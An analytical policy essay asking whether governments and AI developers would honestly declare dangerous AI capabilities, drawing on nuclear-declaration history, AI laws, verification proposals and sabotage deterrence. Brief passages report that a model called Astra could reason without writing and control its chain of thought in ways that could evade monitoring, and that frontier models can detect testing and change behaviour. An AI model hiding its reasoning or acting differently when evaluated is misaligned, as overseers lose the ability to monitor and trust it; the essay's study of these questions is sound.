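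### A contract that depended on a declaration

For several years, OpenAI could have changed the terms of one of the industry's largest partnerships by declaring that it had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI had achieved AGI.

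*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes how the two companies tried to make the charter's definition of AGI workable, since it was far too vague for a contract worth billions. Under a 2023 agreement, which the press revealed in December 2024, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. A court could apply that definition more easily, but it measured earning power, and a company might make $100 billion from a system that fell well short of the charter's description.

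In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft revised their agreement to require an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.

On 27 April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI removed the contractual consequences of declaring AGI. Microsoft's licence is now non-exclusive and runs until 2032. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", in OpenAI's words. Willison concludes that the AGI clause no longer applies, although the announcement does not say so directly.

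The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to object. American presidents had the opposite incentive to OpenAI's, because they could continue aid to Pakistan only while they certified that it had no nuclear bomb. In both cases, a great deal of money depended on a term whose meaning could be disputed. OpenAI and Microsoft settled on fixed dates, which neither could dispute, and the public lost nothing because the clause was designed to protect only the two companies. A safety agreement could not rely on fixed dates, because its purpose is to respond to the capability.

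### What the law requires

Recent laws require developers to report several things, but mostly do not require them to certify that a model has crossed a dangerous capability level set by the government.

| Law | Who or what it covers | Main reporting duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Notify the European Commission within two weeks; report serious incidents |
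| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents to the state within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
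| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Undergo annual independent audits from 2028 |

The European rule comes closest to a count because it uses the number of operations in a model's training. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, though the developer can argue that it does not. A developer knows how many operations a training run will use, so it can notify the Commission before the model exists, and officials can compare the figure with the company's chips and electricity use. But computing power is an imperfect guide to ability. As training becomes more efficient, a model below the threshold may be able to do what once required far more operations. The Commission can designate such a model as posing systemic risk if it finds out about it.

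California's law deals more with what companies say about danger. Large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which the public might otherwise never hear about. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This sensibly avoids punishing honest mistakes, but to prove a lie, a regulator would need evidence of what the company believed.

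The companies' own thresholds remain important under these laws. GovAI describes the early company frameworks as a foundation for the Californian, New York and European rules. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit California's law and the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act (OpenAI, 2026). A state that requires companies to publish and follow their own frameworks can punish a company that violates its framework, but it cannot easily compare a High rating from OpenAI with a critical capability level from Google DeepMind, because the two companies set their thresholds differently.

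Federal evaluations in the United States under a June 2026 executive order are voluntary, so what a company tells the government can depend on its own policy. Google DeepMind "aims" to share information with the authorities if a model has reached a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". It has made no promise to do so when it believes its safeguards have dealt with the risk.

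### When governments test models themselves

Governments can also test models themselves. Before Astra's release, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether outsiders could still monitor the model by reading its chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. According to OpenAI, AISI found that Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at reasoning without writing anything down and at controlling what it did write. AISI concluded that Astra had capabilities that could help it evade monitoring.

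OpenAI published that finding even though it was unwelcome. The tests also show how much a foreign government depends on the company. AISI had limited time and could not finish testing how Astra behaved as an agent. It did not test whether the model actually evaded monitors. In long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80 per cent of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing from the service AISI was using.

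A government needs no such cooperation if the developer publishes a model's weights. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation released an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it had downloaded and run on its own servers. It judged them behind American models in performance and security. The centre belongs to a government that is competing with China, so its choice of tests deserves some scrutiny, but anyone with enough computing power can download the same models and check the results.

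Neither approach would reveal a model that a developer keeps secret and uses only internally. DeepSeek's weights became available after the company finished training, and British officials saw Astra because OpenAI invited them to. OpenAI knew for weeks before the release that Astra might be Critical.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The United States and China agreed on an AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. The two governments published separate accounts that differ in wording.

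| | White House | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", or SI | Artificial intelligence |
| Subject of the dialogue | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For AI-related incidents |

The White House said that the United States and China had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a four-sentence bulletin from the Chinese state news agency, does not use the term. The two governments probably mean the same thing, but researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human abilities, and by that definition a serious incident involving today's models would fall outside the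 American text. Israel and the United States once got through a difficult negotiation by leaving the word "introduce" undefined, and then disagreed about what it had committed Israel to.

The larger gap is that neither account includes a threshold for reporting. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what the two governments would notify each other about. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the Chinese statement as one page long and light on detail.

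The channel is for incidents, and a model can cross a dangerous threshold without causing one. The break-in at Hugging Face in July would presumably have qualified if American officials had considered it serious enough. OpenAI's announcement in August that Astra might be Critical is much harder to count as an incident, because nothing had gone wrong. Chinese officials could read about it on the company's website, but nothing in either government's account of the channel would have required American officials to mention it.

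## Whether states would declare dangerous AI capabilities truthfully

Neither Washington nor Beijing has promised to tell the other when a model developed on its territory becomes dangerous. If they did promise, the nuclear record would help to predict their honesty only if AI shares five features that nuclear weapons roughly had:

1. Governments can define the line.
2. The declaring government knows when a system on its territory has crossed it.
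3. Crossing it changes what rivals do.
4. Outsiders can check the declaration.
5. The declared status lasts long enough to matter.

Governments would have little reason to lie about an AI system crossing a capability threshold if their rivals did not care about it. Many false declarations would be honest mistakes if governments did not know that systems had crossed a threshold.

### Defining the line

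Governments argued for decades about which step made a state nuclear-armed, but a test explosion settled most of these arguments. After the first Soviet test in 1949, British and American weather aircraft caught radioactive particles on paper filters, though some senior American officials doubted the result until they saw more intelligence. Iskander Rehman, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, expects no equivalent way to detect superintelligence. He thinks neither side will be able to tell from its intelligence reports exactly when a rival has reached it, and that people may take some time to accept that it exists.

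Lower thresholds are hard to define too, partly because a model's ability depends on how much computing power is used on each question. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper, notes that many tasks a model cannot do with little reasoning become possible with enough. A model that falls below a threshold when a tester spends ten dollars on each question might therefore exceed it when an attacker spends ten thousand.

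Governments could define a capability threshold by agreeing on the tests, the computing budget and the date. Any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, but so is the IAEA's figure of 8 kg of plutonium, which inspectors have used for decades. In cybersecurity, a developer can offer something close to a nuclear test by showing outsiders a previously unknown software flaw and an attack that exploits it. Biology has no acceptable equivalent, because the most convincing demonstration would be to make the weapon.

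Governments could probably define usable thresholds for some abilities, but a narrow definition would allow declarations that are true and still misleading. A government could correctly report that a model had scored below the threshold on the agreed test while knowing that it was dangerous in other ways, much as American presidents could certify that Pakistan did not "possess" a bomb.

### Knowing when a system has crossed it

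Nuclear weapons programmes mostly belonged to the state, so someone in the government usually knew how advanced they were. In AI, a private company normally finds out first what a model can do, and it may use the model internally for some time before releasing it. OpenAI announced its suspicions about Astra four weeks before the public could use the model, but another company might have kept quiet.

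*The Closing Window* warns that a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model without officials knowing it existed. It recommends mandatory reports on capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, and legal protection for whistleblowers. Rehman thinks a government's ignorance of its own companies' work could also damage diplomacy, because Cold War negotiators relied on a detailed understanding of each side's arsenal.

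Small gaps in detection and reporting add up. If testers noticed a dangerous ability eight times in ten, companies reported nine out of ten such findings to their government, and the government passed on nine out of ten of those reports, a rival would learn of only about 65 per cent of dangerous abilities. The rival could not easily tell which omissions were deliberate, and a dishonest government could exploit this. In Dye's model of disclosure, the more plausible it is that someone has no evidence, the more bad evidence that person can safely withhold. A government that leaves all testing to companies can still plausibly claim that it did not know.

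Abilities can also surface after release, as users find better prompts and connect the model to new tools. An honest declaration that a model is below a capability threshold may therefore become wrong without anyone altering the model. A declared stock of plutonium does not gain new abilities in this way. If the developer has published the model's weights, it cannot withdraw them when a new ability appears.

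Governments can reduce their ignorance, though. Rehman describes a bargain suggested by Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre, in which companies would give the US government more insight into their frontier models and faster access to them. In return, the companies might receive federal sites with enough power for large data centres, or intelligence about foreign adversaries. South Korea's report on its scientists' unauthorised experiments shows that a government can correct the record about work it says it did not order.

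Companies may also exaggerate their AI capabilities, which is a less familiar problem than concealment. Governments with secret bomb programmes usually wanted to seem further from a weapon than they were, whereas an AI company may want to seem further ahead than it is, because investors and customers pay for capability. The direction of the bias probably depends on the consequences of a declaration. A company has a reason to declare early that it has crossed a capability threshold if doing so brings little except publicity, but a reason to declare late if doing so delays a profitable release.

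Foreign governments may take a company's exaggeration for a statement of national strength. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program that mastered the board game Go. The military researchers consistently connected it with American state power, although a company had built it. An American official who repeats a company's claim to Beijing would strengthen that impression, whether or not the claim is true.

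### How rivals would react

Some AI thresholds threaten a rival government much less than others. If Chinese officials learned that an American model could teach novices to make a pathogen, they would mainly worry that criminals or terrorists might use it. They would have reason to tighten checks on laboratories and DNA suppliers, but no reason to attack the United States. A model that could automate AI research is more alarming because it might give one country a lead that others could never close.

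*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares that second situation with a nuclear standoff. Let π be the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, D the damage if it fails, and I the cost of trying. Striking first is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

If I is 1, D is 100 and π is 0.5, the prize must exceed 102. If the enemy's weapons are harder to destroy and π falls to 0.1, the prize must exceed 910. Waiting is therefore the better choice for both sides as long as each can retaliate. Waiting is not safe in the paper's model of a race to AGI, because the leader either dominates the other side completely or loses control of its AI and ruins both.

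The model's most doubtful assumption is that the winner would dominate completely. A country that lost the race would still have its nuclear weapons unless the winner's AI could neutralise them. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempts to do so, in an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something ostensibly harmless, but think either might take that risk if the other's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly.

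The pace of improvement therefore matters as much as the level. Pruet and colleagues argue that a country that is behind has little reason to attack if AI's benefits grow gradually, but much more reason if a small lead can suddenly become decisive. They also observe that models have tended to improve in many areas at once, so the first group to reach one threshold may be the first to reach several. A rival could then infer something about a state's progress in automated research from its declaration about cyberattacks, which makes declaring riskier than the threshold alone would suggest.

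Declarations could also calm a race, depending on what the two sides want. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) contrasts two games, using numbers meant only to rank each side's preferences.

| Outcome for a country | If racing is always tempting | If racing is dangerous for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
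| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

In the middle column, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does, so no declaration of restraint will change its choice. In the right-hand column, let q be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 5q and racing is worth 1 + 2q, so a country should hold back if q is above one third. A credible declaration of restraint is therefore valuable in this game, and it only has to convince the other country that q is above one third.

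OpenAI's declaration that Astra was Critical provoked no visible crisis, and China agreed to an AI dialogue with the United States the same month. But a government's statement about automated research might cause much more alarm than a company's statement about hacking.

### Whether outsiders could check

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, separate checking that a declaration is correct from checking that it is complete, much as nuclear inspectors do. For correctness, inspectors would confirm that the declared models came from the code and data the developer named, and that the test results were genuine. For completeness, they would account for the use of every known data centre and look for hidden ones.

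Six largely independent methods have been proposed for verifying compliance. Three monitor the hardware, through security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. A full version of any one method could in principle verify compliance by itself, but cheats could probably get around the hardware methods until engineers solve several open problems. Governments could start using the human sources much sooner, although the value of these sources depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

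*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars to evade these checks. It therefore sets a high standard for them. For example, evading them should make a prohibited training run take more than a hundred times as long.

History gives some reason for pessimism. AI seems to fall in Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone", where inspections would reveal too much for rivals to agree to them. Baker and colleagues hope to avoid this with methods that confirm a claim about a model without revealing the model, much as a sensor at a Soviet factory did for missiles. In an earlier paper, which Hatz reviews, Mauricio Baker argues that checking AI could become about as manageable as checking nuclear arms if governments focus on chips and develop verification methods early.

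Even very good checks would leave two gaps. Baker and colleagues focus on projects that use thousands of chips for months, but Pruet and colleagues warn that a small data centre could produce advances that nobody outside can see. Inspectors may also confirm a misleading test score. Inspection does not change how much plutonium weighs, but Rendall and colleagues note that frontier models can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour.

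If a state declared that it had crossed a capability threshold, outsiders could for now check the claim fairly well, because the developer can demonstrate the ability. They could not do the same for a claim that the threshold had not been crossed, which is the claim a dishonest government would make.

### Whether the status lasts

A state that built a bomb usually remained one of a handful of nuclear powers for decades. AI leads are much shorter. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best public models whose weights can't be downloaded. In October, Epoch AI, a research group, put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

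METR reported in November that the length of software tasks that models can complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. South Africa took 17 months after its first report to admit that it had built bombs. At METR's rate, the tasks would become about 26 times longer in that time. Task length doesn't measure danger, but the trend shows how quickly an annual disclosure could go out of date. Makrehchi (2025) argues in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* that AI spreads so much faster than nuclear technology that traditional treaties may be too slow.

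A declaration that a developer has built a model that crosses a capability line stays true, but a declaration that no developer has done so may be wrong within weeks and therefore needs an expiry date. An exclusive lead may last only a few months, but a warning is most useful during those months because banks, hospitals and software companies can still prepare before criminals get the same ability.

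### The dispute over the comparison

Several critics think AI and nuclear technology are too different for lessons from one to apply to the other. Apart from the differences in speed, ownership and physical form, Hatz records the critics' objections that AI is useful throughout the economy, whereas nuclear weapons have one narrow purpose, and that experts disagree about how dangerous AI is.

Hatz replies that comparing AI with nuclear weapons can be useful even if the two are not very similar. The comparison provides concepts such as deterrence, helps people avoid policies that would fail, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss by showing that governments once considered equally radical ones. On this view, it is also useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI.

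That defence is fair, but it counts any outcome of the comparison as a success. It is a better reason to use nuclear history to find the right questions than to predict the answers. Predictions do depend on how similar AI is to nuclear technology, and the critics' strongest objections concern speed and private ownership.

The objection that AI is generally useful is weaker against a comparison with nuclear latency than against a comparison with warheads. An enrichment plant also has a legitimate civilian purpose, and outsiders who can see it still have to guess what its owner intends.

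### Threatening sabotage

The most widely debated nuclear-inspired proposal would make it more dangerous for states to declare their AI capabilities truthfully. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect great powers to sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance. They want to turn this threat into a stable form of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state might begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and as a last resort fire missiles at data centres. The proposal also includes talks between the rivals, verification, and placing data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer civilians.

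A threat of this kind gives a government more to lose by declaring. In the first numerical example of the declare-or-hide condition, a government did better to declare if the chance of discovery was at least 30 per cent. If sabotage added 4 to the loss from declaring and 4 to the loss from getting caught, the chance would have to be at least 50 per cent.

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold similarly argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an AI Frontiers article, that a state that fears sabotage has a rational motive to spread false information that understates its progress. He also worries that officials could misread the evidence even without deception. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service and attack, or they might miss an advance in algorithms that needed few chips. Many American officials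 were surprised in January 2025, when DeepSeek released a strong model that had cost much less than American ones.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to several critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their deterrence proposal. In their view, clearer warnings and better verification would at least give rivals an option short of war. They add that a state that protects its data centres against attack and also refuses transparency would confirm its hostile intentions.

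The first part of this reply is reasonable. The second repeats the mistake American officials made about Iraq when they took Saddam Hussein's obstruction as evidence of weapons he no longer had. A government that expects sabotage has good reason to hide the location and weaknesses of its data centres even if it is telling the truth about its models.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme. Inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium after the attacks of June 2025, which shows that a strike can make a programme less open.

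Critics also doubt that the threat would work:

- David Abecassis, in *Refining MAIM*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says such a regime assumes a level of progress that rivals can detect and interrupt in time. Hendrycks and Khoja name one, the point at which AI systems conduct AI research without people. Abecassis thinks superintelligence might follow within days or weeks. They answer that most projections allow months or years.
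- Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that a state which stops its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. It may therefore prefer to take the chance.
- Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, question whether either side could gain a decisive lead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart.
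- Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think better algorithms and chips will eventually make huge data centres unnecessary, leaving less to attack. They also fear that a state might fire on the wrong site because its rival had begun hiding projects.

Hendrycks and Khoja add that red lines need not be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test that limit. Vagueness may well strengthen a threat, since the other side has to avoid anything that might cross the line, but it weakens a declaration because the government making it can choose the most convenient meaning.

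States would have more reason to be honest under MAIM if those that declared a crossing and admitted inspectors received a firm promise against attack. Rivals would have to believe that promise, and the attack on Iran two days after talks in February 2026 will make that harder. Two RAND papers propose alternatives that would make a rival's crossing less frightening. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) would make the country resilient enough to withstand a rival's lead. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Both approaches should make truthful declarations less risky, although resilience would take time to build and AI may advance too quickly to allow much.

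### What governments would probably do

No government has yet faced a binding duty to declare an AI capability, so predictions have to rest on a small number of nuclear cases. They suggest different behaviour under different conditions:

- Open reporting with disclaimed intent, as in Japan, is most likely when the technology has an obvious civilian use, outsiders could estimate much of it anyway, and the government feels safe from attack. A rich country with a strong ally and its own AI testing institute would fit.
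- Tacit silence between allies, as between Israel and the United States, is likely when an acknowledgement would force one of them to act. Suppose Washington had promised to stop selling chips to any country whose armed forces trained a model above some threshold, and a close partner then did so. Both governments would gain by not discussing it.
- Hints, as in Iran, should come from a government that wants concessions or deterrence but cannot yet protect its project. They may be more common in AI, because outsiders have no equivalent of a measured uranium stock against which to judge them.
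- Full announcements, like those of India and Pakistan in 1998, are likely when prestige is high, penalties are mild or temporary, and a rival has just made an announcement of its own.

One country could do several of these at once. The United States might let companies announce abilities that sell, say little about its military models, and keep quiet about an ally's. If governments had to file formal declarations, they would most likely do what South Africa and Iraq did, and accurately declare what others already knew or would soon find. For AI, this would mean a good list of released models that left out some internal and military ones. If a government volunteered that it had a secret model nobody suspected, that would be strong evidence against this prediction.

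A state that says it will not use AI to threaten others will be harder to believe than Japan has been when it says it will not build nuclear weapons. Patell and Guest, who study how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, identify two reasons. Promises and penalties that seem large today may look trivial to a country that has gained overwhelming power, and that country's leaders may change or change their minds. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary.

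One view is that reassurance becomes more feasible if adversaries are unsure how capable American AI is and what Washington intends. A truthful declaration of a major breakthrough would then make the reassurance less believable by removing some of that uncertainty.

### Designing the declaration

Governments can't change most of these conditions quickly, but they can choose what a declaration contains, who sees it and what follows from it.

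| Design | Nuclear case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A graded scale | Yes-or-no certificates hid Pakistan's progress | A fuller answer tells rivals more about a lead |
| A confidential report | States shared more intelligence once the IAEA protected it better | Secrecy can keep facts from officials and legislators who need them |
| Precautionary wording | The IAEA's threshold marks where nobody can rule out a bomb | The label can stay the same while models improve |
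| No automatic penalty | The threat of an aid cut-off discouraged honest answers about Pakistan | Crossing a line may have no consequences |
| Leniency for late correction | South Korea received only a reprimand | Governments may wait until discovery is close |
| Outside testing | Laboratory samples exposed North Korea's omissions | Testers see only the models they can reach |

A graded scale would probably help most. Pruet and colleagues suggest two national measures that could be part of one. The first is the rate at which a country can produce AI output of a given quality. The second is how long it would take to concentrate its computing power on a national purpose once it decided to, which closely resembles breakout time. Both depend on physical equipment, so outsiders could estimate them. They measure how much AI a country could use but not how dangerous it is, so governments would still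 need to report test scores, with the computing budget and date of each test. A small change on a scale is also less dramatic than a switch from "no" to "yes", so governments should find it easier to admit.

Whether to publish the result depends on the capability threshold. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes a game-theory finding that knowing too much about a rival's progress can make a catastrophe more likely, because competitors spend less on safety. That is an argument for reporting advances in automated research confidentially, perhaps to an international body that announces only a conclusion. The argument is much weaker for abilities that help criminals, because hospitals and software companies cannot prepare for a danger they don't know about. Confidential reports should also go to legislators, since secrecy about Israel's bomb left even senior American officials uninformed.

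Precautionary wording suits AI because capability tests are so uncertain. An official who says that nobody can rule out a threshold crossing admits less than one who confirms it, and can speak sooner. Such statements could expire after a few months, so that they stay informative, unless the government replaced them with a firm finding or explained what it still could not measure.

The case for dropping automatic penalties is that they give everyone involved, including the government that would have to impose them, a reason to avoid the truth. The confidence-building measures that *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* recommends can work without penalties because they do not limit anyone's forces. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes secure channels between senior AI and cybersecurity officials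 at an early stage, so that neither country mistakes rapid progress for preparations to attack, and binding limits later.

Openness may not be enough if the gains from cheating are very large. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think enforcement would then have to be very strong, and they find few concrete proposals for such enforcement. A sensible compromise would be to penalize only concealment and to respond to declarations only with talks and stronger security.

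Leniency for late corrections matters more in AI than it did in nuclear safeguards, because some abilities will surface after an honest report. A government could have, for example, 60 days to correct its declaration after learning of a new ability, provided it did so before anyone else raised it. That condition would remove most of the benefit of waiting to disclose until inspectors get close, as Iraq did. The arrangement would still depend on rivals not treating each correction as proof of more secrets, which no rule can guarantee.

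Outside testers can catch both exaggeration and concealment, but only if they have enough time and access. British testers could not finish their work on Astra, even with OpenAI's cooperation. They would have even more trouble with a model whose developer denied its existence. Governments would depend mainly on intelligence agencies and on employees willing to report such a model, so legal protection for whistleblowers is probably the easiest improvement to make now. It would help least in countries where employees could expect prison for speaking to foreign inspectors.
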